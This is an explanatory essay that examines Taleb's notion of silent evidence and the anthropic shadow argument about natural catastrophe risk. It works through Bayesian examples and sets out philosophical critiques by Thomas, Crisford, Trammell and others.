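# Taleb's silent evidence and the anthropic shadow: does survivorship bias distort estimates of catastrophe risk?

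## What does Taleb mean by silent evidence?

Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who came through a selection process as typical of all who entered it, such as judging all companies by those still in business or all soldiers by those who came home. In *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) uses the term "silent evidence" for the failures that leave no trace in the record from which people draw conclusions. The book is about rare events with large consequences that nobody saw coming. Taleb, a trader by profession, takes most of his cases from finance and history.

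The idea matters for catastrophe risk because the human species is a survivor too. If a disaster had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to record it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that estimates based on the past therefore make such disasters look rarer than they are, an effect they named the anthropic shadow. Philosophers dispute whether the argument works, and much of the dispute is about a step Taleb had already taken when he moved from stories about other people's survival to a claim about humanity's own.

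### Diagoras and the painted tablets

Taleb opens his eighth chapter, on page 100, with a story from Cicero. Someone shows Diagoras, who does not believe in the gods, painted tablets of worshippers who prayed and then survived a shipwreck. The tablets are supposed to prove that prayer keeps people from drowning. Diagoras asks where he can find the pictures of those who prayed and then drowned.

The original story, in book three of Cicero's dialogue *De Natura Deorum* (45 BC), differs slightly from Taleb's version. On the island of Samothrace, a friend shows Diagoras the votive pictures that sailors gave in thanks for being rescued, and says their number proves that the gods care about people. Diagoras replies that there are no pictures anywhere of the people who drowned at sea. He doesn't mention whether they had prayed. Taleb adds that they had, which strengthens the objection, because the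 death of a man who never prayed doesn't challenge a belief in prayer.

Cicero follows this with a second anecdote, which Taleb leaves out but which arguably shows better statistical reasoning. Diagoras is aboard a ship in a storm, and the frightened crew blame the storm on his atheism. He points to other ships in trouble on the same course, which would now be called a comparison group, and asks whether each of them is carrying a Diagoras too.

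Taleb calls Cicero a Stoic and credits him with the insight, but both claims need qualifying. In the first book of *De Natura Deorum*, Cicero sides with the sceptical Academy, a school that withheld judgment on uncertain claims. He gives the Diagoras stories to a character named Cotta, who uses them to attack the Stoic doctrine of divine providence. At the end of the dialogue, Cicero judges that the Stoic speaker came nearer to the truth.

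Suppose that 1,000 sailors meet bad storms and 800 of them pray, but prayer makes no difference and half of each group drowns. These 1,000 sailors are the cohort, which is everyone who started the process, including those who later failed. Of the 800 who prayed, 400 live and each hang up a tablet. A visitor to the temple finds 400 pictures of people who prayed and lived, and no picture of anyone else.

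Conditional probability is the chance that one thing is true given that another is true. To judge whether prayer works, the believer needs to compare the chance that a sailor survives given that he prayed with the chance that he survives given that he did not pray. Here both are one half. The pictures on the temple wall show only the chance that a sailor survived given that his picture hangs there, which is 100 percent whether or not prayer works.

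Bayes's rule gives the amount by which the tablets should change someone's beliefs. Take two hypotheses, that prayer has no effect and leaves the survival rate at 50 percent, and that it raises the rate to 90 percent. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and the rule multiplies the odds between the two by the ratio of their likelihoods. A tablet is certain to show a survivor under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. A visitor who mistook each tablet for a random draw from all who prayed would instead divide 0.9 by 0.5 and count each survivor as favouring prayer by a factor of 1.8. Ten tablets would then multiply the odds by about 357.

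The number of tablets would be informative if the visitor also knew how many sailors had prayed. If 800 had prayed, 400 tablets would be strong evidence against a protective effect, since a 90 percent survival rate would have produced about 720.

Taleb treats the distortion as measurable. On pages 101 and 102 he defines bias as a systematic difference between what people see and what is there, like a scale that always adds a few pounds. He says people may be able to calculate the error and correct for it by counting the dead along with the living.

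### Luck that looks like skill

Much of the chapter concerns success. On page 105, Taleb complains that studies of millionaires find traits that rich people share, such as courage and optimism, and conclude that these traits made them rich. People who failed seldom write memoirs, and publishers seldom want them, but he expects that many of these people were brave and optimistic too. A trait can explain success only if those who failed lacked it. Taleb applies the same reasoning to Balzac. If dozens of comparable novels perished, Balzac was still talented, but his talent was less unusual than his readers suppose.

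Taleb goes further with the millionaires and attributes the difference between the rich and the failed mostly to luck. He asserts this on the basis of a thought experiment, without counting the failures.

Taleb makes a stronger case about fund managers, using a computer simulation. He creates a cohort of investors who choose at random, removes the losers every year, and ends up with a few who have beaten the market year after year. This shows that such records can arise without skill, but not that any particular manager lacks it. Showing that would require comparing the number of long winning records in the real industry with the number that chance alone would produce, which again requires knowing how many managers started.

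In a note on page 318, Taleb explains why the visible cases are more misleading in some fields than in others. The best result in a group depends more on how widely the results vary than on their average. A man whose weight fluctuates is more likely to have a photograph in which he looks very thin than a man whose weight is lower on average but steady. Novelists' fortunes vary far more than doctors' do, so Taleb is willing to judge doctors as a group from the ones he can see, but he won't judge writers that way.

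### The irradiated rats

On page 107 Taleb turns to a form of the problem that he considers more vicious, in which the process that sorts people also harms everyone who goes through it. His example is a newspaper article that attributed the brutality of Russian gangsters in Brooklyn to their years in the Gulag, the Soviet labour camps. Many prisoners died there, so perhaps the camps hardened nobody and simply killed the weaker men.

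Taleb illustrates this by replacing the prisoners with rats in an imaginary laboratory. He exposes thousands of rats, of every build and state of health, to rising doses of radiation. The weakest die at each dose. Every surviving rat is weaker than it was at the start, but the survivors as a group are stronger than the general rat population. An observer who never looks at the dead rats would conclude that radiation makes rats stronger.

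Suppose half the rats have a strength of 10 and the other half a strength of 4, for an average of 7. The dose takes 2 points off every rat and kills any rat that falls below 3. Only the stronger half survives, now at 8, so the average has risen by 1 even though each survivor has lost 2 points. Taleb points out that the illusion arises only if the rats or the treatment vary. Identical rats given an identical dose would all die, or would all live and be visibly worse off.

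Taleb adds that the bias "can hide best when its impact is largest", because the most lethal risks remove the most victims from view. This is too strong as a general law. If a higher dose in the example took off 4 points, the weak rats would die as before, but the strong ones would end at 6, below the original average, and the observer could see that something was wrong with the treatment. Death hides the harm only when losing the weak rats raises the average by more than the treatment lowers the survivors' scores. The claim fits best when a danger either kills outright or leaves no trace, as with an asteroid that either hits or misses.

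### Casanova's lucky star

Taleb thinks the most serious form of silent evidence is the illusion of stability, in which people who survive a danger later underestimate how great it was. His example is Giacomo Casanova, the Venetian adventurer who left twelve volumes of memoirs. Whenever Casanova got into trouble, something turned up, perhaps a new patron or an old one with a poor memory, and he came to believe he had a lucky star. Taleb's explanation is that there have been a great many adventurers, and most of those ruined by misfortune wrote nothing, while the few who kept recovering had both the material for a book and the time to write it.

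Taleb makes the same point about New York. On page 114 he quotes a newspaper interview with a 77-year-old economist who took the city's recoveries from past troubles as evidence of its resilience. Taleb supposes that Carthage and Tyre had eloquent citizens who reasoned the same way until their cities fell.

Suppose that 1,000 adventurers each face ten crises, and that each crisis kills half of those who meet it. About 500 are left after the first crisis, 31 after the fifth and one after the tenth. Any given adventurer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is about 62 percent, so it needs no special explanation when a Casanova appears. Even though he has survived ten crises, he still has a 50 percent chance of dying in the eleventh.

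Taleb's remedy, which he calls the "reference point argument" (p. 119), is to compute the odds from everyone who started in the cohort, never from the position of the winner. In this example, the remedy gives exactly the true risk of one half, because the thousand adventurers meet about 1,998 crises in total and die in about 999 of them. The survivor's own history contains ten crises and no deaths.

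Correcting for silent evidence requires a list of everyone who started, survivors or not, and somebody has to decide who belongs on it. Philosophers use the term "reference class" for the group you treat your own case as a sample of. Casanova might belong with all adventurers or only with those who had rich patrons, and the two groups could have quite different odds of survival. The choice is harder for New York because cities differ from one another more than adventurers do, and there are fewer of them.

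### From Casanova to the human species

Taleb himself extends silent evidence to the survival of species, including our own. He observes on page 108 that fossils preserve only a fraction of the species that ever lived, so a count of known extinctions is too low and life is more fragile than it looks. He adds that humans descend from risk takers whose risks happened to succeed, and he compares anyone who defends such risks by their results to a Russian roulette player who approves of the game because he survived and kept the money.

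On page 117 Taleb introduces the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a rule from the philosophy of probability under which a person reasons as if they were drawn at random from all actual observers in their reference class. He describes it as a generalisation of the Casanova bias to our own existence. This description is loose, because SSA is a rule for working out how probable a piece of evidence is, and people can follow it without being biased. SSA also concerns observers who actually exist, whereas Taleb then pictures all possible worlds as little Casanovas, one of which is still alive to talk about its luck. Nobody can count the worlds in which humanity died out, or say whether there are any, whereas someone could in principle have counted the adventurers of eighteenth-century Europe.

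Taleb then divides histories into "rosy" ones and "bleak" ones, where the bleak ones end in extinction. Anyone writing about history must be living in a rosy one. So when people ask why the bubonic plague did not kill more of humanity, he distrusts answers that appeal to the nature of the disease. He replies on page 120 that if the plague had killed more people, the observers would not be here to ask. This holds for a plague that killed everyone, but a plague 50% deadlier than the real one would still have left plenty of people to write its history, though perhaps not the same people. The fact that somebody must be alive to ask the question therefore cannot explain why the plague was not 50% deadlier.

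In the notes at the back of the book (pages 317 and 318), Taleb writes that silent evidence is called survivorship bias in statistics, anthropic bias in physics and the wrong reference class in the philosophy of probability. He thus treats the drowned sailors and the extinct worlds as examples of the same problem. For the anthropic version, he refers readers to Nick Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, which studies observation selection effects, the distortions that arise because we get evidence only where someone is in a position to observe it.

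Taleb makes his strongest claim one page later, in a note on the reference point argument, where he writes that "you cannot compute probabilities if your survival is part of the condition" under which the process unfolds. Before the first crisis, an adventurer's chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. Given that he is alive afterwards, the chance that he survived is 1. It would still be 1 if the crises had been almost harmless, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous they were.

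In the main text, Taleb says that one may be able to correct the bias (page 102), and he warns only against computing the odds naively, without allowing for the condition that we exist (page 118). But in the note on page 319, he rules out any correction where the survivor is also the person calculating the odds. That would make one's own survival different in kind from the survival of the sailors on the temple wall, and Taleb gives no separate argument for such a difference. Three years later, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom took the more hopeful view and set out to calculate how large the distortion is.

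## What is the anthropic shadow, and how is it calculated?

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) treat the problem as one of sampling, because people can know only about past events that were compatible with somebody being around to study them. Their subject is existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. They deal mainly with natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists often estimate from traces in the ground.

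### One catastrophe

P is the chance that one particular catastrophe happened during a fixed period of the past, and Q is the chance that the human line survived if it did. There are three possible histories. With probability 1 − P, the catastrophe doesn't happen and we are here. With probability PQ, it happens and we survive. With probability P(1 − Q), it happens and we don't survive.

Since we exist, the history in which we died out is excluded. The other two have a combined probability of 1 − P + PQ, and the catastrophe accounts for PQ of that. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, is therefore:

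PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Q is at most 1, so this can never be greater than P.

The paper's example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. The example assumes an even chance of such an eruption in a million years of human evolution (P = 0.5) and a 10 percent chance that humanity would survive it (Q = 0.1). PQ is then 0.05 and the denominator is 0.55, which gives 1/11, or about 9 percent.

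The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary planets like Earth. On 500 of them, no eruption occurs and the inhabitants live. The other 500 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption, although half of the original 1,000 had one.

To measure the gap, Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this conditional probability. They name the result the overconfidence parameter:

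(1 − P + PQ) / Q

In the example it is 0.55 divided by 0.1, or 5.5.

One of the three, Ćirković, had already used the model and its numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) to argue that Earth's past is a poor guide to how dangerous other habitable planets are. He called both values "quite conservative" but gave no evidence for them, and a 90 percent chance of extinction is a severe assumption about any eruption. The 5.5 shows how the formula behaves and is not an estimate of the danger from volcanoes.

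### Why the factor has no upper limit

The overconfidence parameter can also be written as (1 − P)/Q + P, which shows that its size comes almost entirely from dividing by Q. The deadlier the event, the smaller Q is and the larger the parameter becomes.

| Chance of survival (Q) | Factor if P = 0.5 | Factor if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99.01 |
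| 0.001 | 500.5 | 990.01 |

For a harmless event the factor is 1, so the estimate is not distorted. For a rare event it is close to 1/Q. Among equally deadly events, the factor is larger for the rarer ones, for which we also have the least historical data.

When Q is zero, nobody survives the event, so every inhabited planet has a past without one. The conditional probability is therefore zero whether P is one in a billion or 99 percent, and the factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on the historical record are completely unreliable for an event certain to wipe out humanity. They use this conclusion against arguments that particle colliders are safe because Earth has lasted so long.

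### A series of disasters

The paper sketches a second model for a planet with a long history, which has had many chances to suffer a disaster. The model divides the past into n periods, each with the same chance P of a disaster, and each disaster has the same chance Q of leaving survivors. Someone is alive at the end only if the inhabitants survived every disaster. The probability of a particular record is therefore the ordinary probability of getting that many disasters in n periods, multiplied by Q once for each disaster.

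With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, a planet has a 55 percent chance of getting through one period and about a 9 percent chance of getting through four. If P is 0.1 instead, the four-period chance rises to about 69 percent. Ćirković and colleagues apply this calculation to a large set of Earth-like planets with different hazards to find the density of observers, which is highest on planets where disasters are rare or mild.

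The authors then treat both P and Q as unknown. They first give every combination of values the same probability, then work out how a surviving planet's record should change those probabilities. A record with no disasters carries no information about how deadly a disaster would be. If the planet's inhabitants survived several, such disasters are unlikely to kill nearly everyone.

They plot the result for a planet whose inhabitants have survived two disasters in four periods. The curve peaks at P = 0.5, the observed frequency of disasters, so the best single estimate of P needs no correction for the inhabitants' survival. They do not mention this. They call a simulation of many such worlds the obvious next step, and expect the values of P and Q among the survivors to be "strongly biased".

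### The empty corner of the diagram

For real hazards, Ćirković and colleagues distinguish between the causes of catastrophes and the traces that past catastrophes have left. Asteroids and comets whose orbits cross Earth's cause impacts, which leave craters and glass formed by shock. Hot spots under the crust cause supervolcanic eruptions, which leave collapsed craters, ash beds and layers in ice cores. A forecast should rest on the causes, but risk analysts often have only the traces and must infer the causes from them.

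A diagram in the paper shows what the traces leave out. Time runs from left to right, from the formation of the Earth to the present, and severity increases from bottom to top. A sloping line, called the anthropic compatibility boundary, cuts off the upper right corner. Events above the line would have been too severe and too recent for us to be here now. This region is the anthropic shadow.

The boundary slopes because life needs time to recover. In a footnote, the authors imagine that some dinosaurs had become intelligent before the Chicxulub impact about 66 million years ago. The impact would have killed those observers, and the planet would probably still have been unable to produce new ones two million years later. Observers could still evolve much later, as we did. Our past can therefore include a very severe event only if it happened long enough ago, so recent events must have been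 milder.

Ćirković observes that a large catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but that we can't expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented our existence. For example, nobody could find evidence that an asteroid 100 kilometres across hit Earth in the last million years, so the lack of such evidence does not show that these impacts have a negligible probability.

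"Anthropic Shadow" plots the craters in the 2010 Earth Impact Database by size and age as a possible illustration of the effect. The corner for large, recent craters is empty, and Chicxulub is the one clear outlier. The paper acknowledges that the ages of many craters are poorly known.

The plot is weak evidence for the shadow, because it would probably look similar without one. If impacts of a certain size happen once in 100 million years on average, there is a 99 percent chance of finding none in the last million years, even if such impacts have no effect on whether observers survive. Erosion also removes small craters sooner than large ones, so the old craters that remain tend to be large. To detect the shadow, one would have to show that the plot has fewer large, recent craters than expected from rarity and erosion alone.

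Chicxulub also makes the direction of the bias uncertain. The formula assumes that we would certainly exist if no catastrophe had happened, but Ćirković argues that a smaller impact 66 million years ago would also have left no humans, because the mass extinction opened the way for our ancestors. Suppose the impact had an even chance of happening, and humans had a 10 percent chance of evolving with it and a 5 percent chance without it. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is then two thirds, so the record would make impacts look more common than they are. Ćirković accepts in a footnote that any observers will find enough upheaval in their past to have driven their evolution, even if the true rate of catastrophes is lower than Earth's record suggests.

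### Which hazards are affected

Ćirković and colleagues expect the shadow to lower the estimates for hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, that are sufficiently uncertain, and whose frequency people estimate largely from Earth's own record. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (brief, extremely powerful flashes of radiation from space), and very strong solar flares.

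The third condition matters because evidence from elsewhere does not depend on our survival in the same way. An asteroid that hits the Moon leaves a crater there without harming anyone on Earth, so our records can include even the largest lunar impacts. Lunar craters also last much longer because erosion on the Moon is far weaker. However, "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) described the Moon as of limited practical use. Scientists could not precisely date large numbers of its craters, and most of the big ones came from an unusual burst of impacts around 3.8 to 4 billion years ago, so they are a poor guide to normal times.

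Astronomers can estimate how often supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur by counting them in galaxies similar to the Milky Way, where an explosion that sterilised a planet would still be visible from here. Earth's history alone could not show that a passing star or black hole is unlikely to destroy the Earth or throw it out of its orbit, because no observers would exist after such an encounter. But astronomers know from surveys of nearby stars roughly how many stars there are in our part of the galaxy and how massive they are, so they can estimate the chance without using our survival as evidence.

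"Anthropic Shadow" concedes in a footnote that even for asteroids, telescope searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger. The paper keeps craters in the argument partly because the searches might have missed a population of large, dark objects. Its best example is supervolcanoes, for which almost all the evidence is found on Earth. It adds that the Toba eruption conceivably cut the human population to about 1,000, although Ćirković had described that figure three years earlier as a speculative hypothesis.

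### Comparison with Taleb

*The Black Swan* and Ćirković's first version of the anthropic shadow model both date from 2007. The 2010 paper does not cite Taleb, but both arguments draw on Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, which the paper cites as a survey of the subject.

Taleb's silent evidence and the anthropic shadow differ in whether the failures can be counted. Other people could have kept a list of Taleb's drowned worshippers and ruined adventurers, but the failures in the 2010 paper are planets where nobody is left to keep a list. Instead of a cohort, the authors use a set of imagined worlds, whose proportions depend on the values they choose for P and Q.

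Other planetary systems offer the closest available substitute for the evidence missing from Earth's record. Ćirković points to Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star where astronomers had found signs of about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as in our solar system. Any Earth-like planet there probably suffers much heavier bombardment. Studying enough systems like this would show how dangerous a typical planet is, including those where no intelligent life has survived.

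Unlike Taleb in his note on the reference point argument, Ćirković and colleagues give up on the historical record only for events that nobody could survive. They think analysts can correct the bias for all other events once they have more realistic models.

### What the 5.5 compares

It is unclear how to make that correction, because the paper's explanation of its example is ambiguous. It gives the real chance of an eruption as 5.5 times "our initial estimate". Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, calls the paper's position "somewhat difficult to decipher". When he quotes this sentence, he asks whether the "initial estimate" is meant to be the observed frequency.

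In the derivation, 1/11 is the probability that someone would assign to a past eruption if they knew that P is 0.5 and that humanity survived, but had not yet looked at the geology. It is not an estimate of P, which this person already knows. Nor could anyone observe it as a frequency in a single period, because a single period either contains an eruption or does not.

Over many periods, 1/11 does become the expected frequency of eruptions in a surviving species' record. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, a species that has survived 22 periods will have had about two eruptions on average, compared with about 11 if eruptions were harmless. The observed frequency f would therefore be well below P.

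A risk analyst has the reverse problem. She has counted the eruptions, so she knows f and wants to find P. The formula gives the record to expect when P is already known, so she can't assume that multiplying f by the same factor will recover P. If she finds two eruptions in 22 periods, for example, multiplying 1/11 by 5.5 gives one half, but that isn't necessarily the true chance.

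## Does a survivor's record mislead the survivor?

Whether the analyst should correct her count depends on how she came to be looking at a survivor. Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart and seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow it. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little evidence for the diet, because David could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten followers of the diet at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence that the diet is healthy.

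Suppose 1 percent of people on the diet reach 100 if it has no effect, and 5 percent do if it works. If ten random recruits all reach 100, the odds that the diet works go up by a factor of 5 to the tenth power, or nearly 10 million. The odds don't change if David chose the ten people because they had reached 100.

Casanova's survival is also stronger evidence for some observers than for others. The earlier hypothesis was that each crisis kills half of those who meet it, and a milder one is that it kills one in ten. A friend who had followed Casanova from the start and saw him survive all ten crises should multiply the odds on the milder hypothesis by about 357. A reader who has heard of him only because one of the thousand adventurers lived to write memoirs should multiply them by only about 1.6, because there was a 62 percent chance of at least one survivor even if each crisis killed half.

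Casanova is in the friend's position, because he did not pick his own life from survivors' memoirs. *How to Select Observers* (2020) distinguishes picking a case from a set from being the case, and finds that selection effects tend to arise only with picking. If each crisis kills half of the adventurers who face it, Casanova's record misleads him badly, but only one adventurer in 1,024 ends up with such a record.

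Thomas accepts that a species studying its own past doesn't exactly fit either of David's methods. Nobody searched for an inhabited planet and picked Earth, but no human followed Earth from the start either. Defenders of the anthropic shadow think that the need for a living observer has the same effect as David's search for old people.

Thomas questions this with an example about fishing. Sarah uses a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches, which tells her little about any smaller fish in the pond. But if she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the six-inch holes would be evidence that there are no small ones. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine what she can infer. She also has to consider what she learns from having that particular net, just as members of a species have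 to consider what they learn from being alive.

### The supervolcano and the barking dog

In Thomas's main case, each period is one generation of Earthlings and the catastrophe is again a supervolcanic eruption. Jack belongs to generation n. He knows Q and finds that eruptions have occurred with frequency f, none of them fatal. Thomas argues that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as he could confidently estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by flipping it many times.

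Thomas extends the coin example to show why the risk of extinction makes no difference. Jacob flips a coin n times to find out how biased it is. Each time his dog Gemma sees heads, she has a 1 − Q chance of barking, but she never barks. If Jacob had not seen the flips, her silence would be evidence that there were few heads. Once he has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. If there were ten heads and Q is 0.1, the chance that she stays silent is one in ten billion, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased.

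Heads correspond to eruptions and barks to extinctions. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) similarly argues that reasoning about selection applies to anything whose selection is uncertain, whether or not it is an observer.

Now take a species that has survived 110 periods and found ten eruptions, with Q at 0.1. The observed frequency is 1/11, and multiplying it by 5.5 gives 1/2. Here is how well each value of P accounts for the evidence:

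| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for 110 periods | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/11, by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1 |
| Ten eruptions, given survival | 0.13 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/2, by about 840,000 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1/11, by about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |

If P is 1/2, the few species that survive will have had about ten eruptions on average. If P is 1/11, they will have had about one, so a survivor who finds ten has some reason to think that P is higher than 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect, and it is real. But a species that faced an even chance of such an eruption in every period would almost never survive 110 periods, so its survival is far stronger evidence against a P of 1/2 than the ten eruptions are for it.

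The two effects cancel exactly, in the sense that the value of P that best fits all the evidence is the observed frequency. The probability of surviving with ten eruptions in 110 periods is proportional to P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × Q¹⁰. The last factor is the same for every value of P, and the rest is highest when P is 10/110, or 1/11. Jack doesn't need to know Q, provided his initial beliefs about P and Q were independent. This is also why the curve in "Anthropic Shadow" for two disasters in four periods peaked at one half.

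A longer record gives a narrower peak, and Jack's prior beliefs still matter a great deal when the record is short. Even so, the analyst's record of two eruptions in 22 periods favours 1/11 over 1/2 by about 5,000 to 1.

Survivors always observe a frequency of zero for an event that nobody can survive. Thomas agrees that zero is probably an underestimate of the true probability P, since P cannot be lower than zero, but he says the same of the observed frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. Someone who initially considered all values of P equally likely would estimate the chance of heads on the next flip at 1 in 1,002. The same calculation applies to a fatal eruption after 1,000 periods without one.

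Multiplying an observed frequency by 5.5 is therefore a mistake. Thomas compares it to base-rate neglect, ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence. If the odds are 10,000 to 1 that a patient has a disease, and a negative test favours health by 100 to 1, the odds are still 100 to 1 that he has it. Jack's long survival provides the base rate, and it points strongly to a low P before he counts any eruptions.

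### An extinction that nobody could observe

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that Jacob could have heard his dog bark, whereas we could never have observed our own extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) use this point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* to warn against treating Earth's long survival as evidence that such disasters are rare. They argue that any observer must find that their own species has survived so far.

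Toby Crisford had already faced this reply in 2022, when he published an argument much like Thomas's. He imagined a planet where a catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green but never kills anyone. People who still see a blue sky can ignore its colour and count the catastrophes. Jonas Moss objected that the comparison leaves out the essential feature of extinction, which could be restored by imagining worms that cannot live under a green sky. Moss argued that a blue sky is certain from this "worm's-eye view", so the worms should treat it as given when they calculate probabilities.

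For the species with ten eruptions, Moss's method would discard the evidence from survival and keep only the evidence that favours 1/2 by 840,000 to 1. The two would no longer cancel, so the anthropic shadow would return.

Crisford answered with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires once in 1,000 pulls of the trigger, and another fires 999 times in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. On the worm's-eye view, he has learned nothing about which gun he holds, because he could not have observed his own death. That view implies he should be willing to switch guns if he has to play again.

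Imagine 2,000 players, half of whom pick each gun. About 1,000 survive the first round, and 999 of them hold the safer gun. About 998 will survive the second round if they all keep their guns, but only about two will if they all switch. An outside observer would bet on the players who keep their guns, and Crisford sees no reason for the players themselves to think differently.

This persuaded Moss, who conceded that the worm's-eye view treats survival as certain when learning from the past but as uncertain when deciding what to do next. Moss was still uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence", but later added a note withdrawing the original argument.

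Will Howard raised a similar objection in the online discussion of Thomas's paper. In his game, a player who survives many draws from a jar in which a red ball means extinction then chooses between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent risk of extinction. Everyone who reaches the choice has seen only green balls, so Howard expected them to trust the jar too much. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Safer jars leave more survivors, and Bayes's rule already accounts for this. The players still need prior beliefs that roughly match the jars they are likely to meet.

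Someone could still object that a roulette player is alive before he pulls the trigger, whereas humans did not exist for most of Earth's history. Thomas responds by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack. Mars has no risk of extinction, so Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and she could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone there. She has no reason to ignore Earth's survival, and she should conclude that P is close to f.

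In Thomas's setup, Jack and Jill both know Q, the history of eruptions, that there is one of them on each planet, and that each of them is either Jack or Jill. Jack knows only one thing that Jill does not, which is "I am Jack". Whatever the value of P, their shared evidence leaves Jack two possibilities, that he is Jack or that he is Jill, and Thomas thinks these should count as equally likely. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no reason to change his estimate of P, so he should agree with Jill.

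Barlow (2024) states a similar principle mathematically in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*. An outside observer telephones a cell and finds somebody in it, and the two share everything they know. Barlow argues that they should then assign the same probabilities to events in the world. He notes that some authors reject principles of this kind.

Jill's agreement with Jack also depends on how she came to study Earth. She examined it because it was her neighbour, and would have done so whether or not anyone had survived there. If she had searched the galaxy for an inhabited planet and stopped at the first one she found, she would be in the same position as David with his centenarians. The remaining defence of the anthropic shadow relies on a galaxy with many such planets.

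### How many observers are there?

A fatal eruption also differs from a barking dog because it changes how many people ever live. This could matter to someone who knows that he exists but not who he is. If he thinks a world of 10 people and a world of 100 are equally likely, learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by a factor of 10, because his chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 in that world and 1 in 100 in the larger one. If a coin toss decided the size of the population, his confidence in heads could not match its known chance both before and after he learned his name.

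Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, where they know who they are. He would not give up ordinary reasoning about coins because of the strange case of someone who has no idea who they are, but he expects this view to be controversial.

The best-known rules for such cases are SSA, which treats people as random draws from the actual observers in their reference class, and the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers. According to Barlow, SIA with some plausible extensions would make people certain that the universe is infinite before they had observed anything, which is an awkward result.

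Philip Trammell, an economist who took part in the discussion of Thomas's paper, tested both rules on a world that lasts at most two years and has one observer in each year. The chance that a supervolcano ends the world after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two values are equally likely to begin with. The observer in year two wants to know how likely it is that the risk was 1/2.

Under SSA, she multiplies the chance that the world lasted two years by the chance of being its second observer instead of its first. This gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if the risk was high and 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/20 if it was low, so the probability that the risk was high is 5/14, or about 36 percent. Under SIA, she weights each possible observer by the chance that they would exist. The weights for year two are 1/2 and 9/10, which again give 5/14. If there were an anthropic shadow, she would have learned nothing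 from surviving the first year, and the probability that the risk was high would still be 1/2.

The rules can disagree in more complicated cases. If the world could last three years, the observer in year two assigns the high risk a probability of about 40 percent under SSA and 36 percent under SIA. Trammell attributes the difference to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity's future is probably short because we would otherwise be living unusually early in human history. Lukas Finnveden found a similar gap with two planets that share the same unknown risk, where SSA gives 38.5 percent. That figure rises to about 41 percent with an unlimited number of planets, so survival still lowers the probability of the high risk.

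Crisford did find one way to recover the full effect, which requires a very large number of inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at our own point in history. In Trammell's example, the observer in year two would compare herself only with others in year two. With enough planets, some are sure to reach year two whether the risk is 1/2 or 1/10. Under SSA, she is then equally likely to find herself there on either hypothesis, so the probability of the higher risk stays at 50 percent. SIA still puts it at 5/14, because more observers reach year two if the risk is low.

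The appeal to many planets resembles the usual explanation of why Earth is so well suited to life, which is that most planets are unsuitable but observers can live only on suitable ones. When the blogger Scott Alexander raised this parallel, Trammell replied that Earth's survival is evidence about Earth and does not show that other planets are safe. Thomas's criticism therefore does not undermine Ćirković's warning against using Earth's past to judge other habitable planets.

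Even the narrow reference class produces the full effect only if the planets share the same risk. If half of them have a risk of 1/2 and the other half a risk of 1/10, then 5 out of every 14 observers in year two live on the dangerous planets, and the answer is 5/14 again. Supervolcanoes are probably closer to this case, since their risk depends on each planet's geology. The defence works better for a hazard that depends on the laws of physics and so would be equally likely everywhere.

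Crisford considers the narrow reference class arbitrary and hard to define outside a simple model. Observers at "our point in history" could be those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after their ancestors acquired language. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom says that a scientifically respectable conclusion should not depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Bostrom uses this test against the doomsday argument, and Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails it too.

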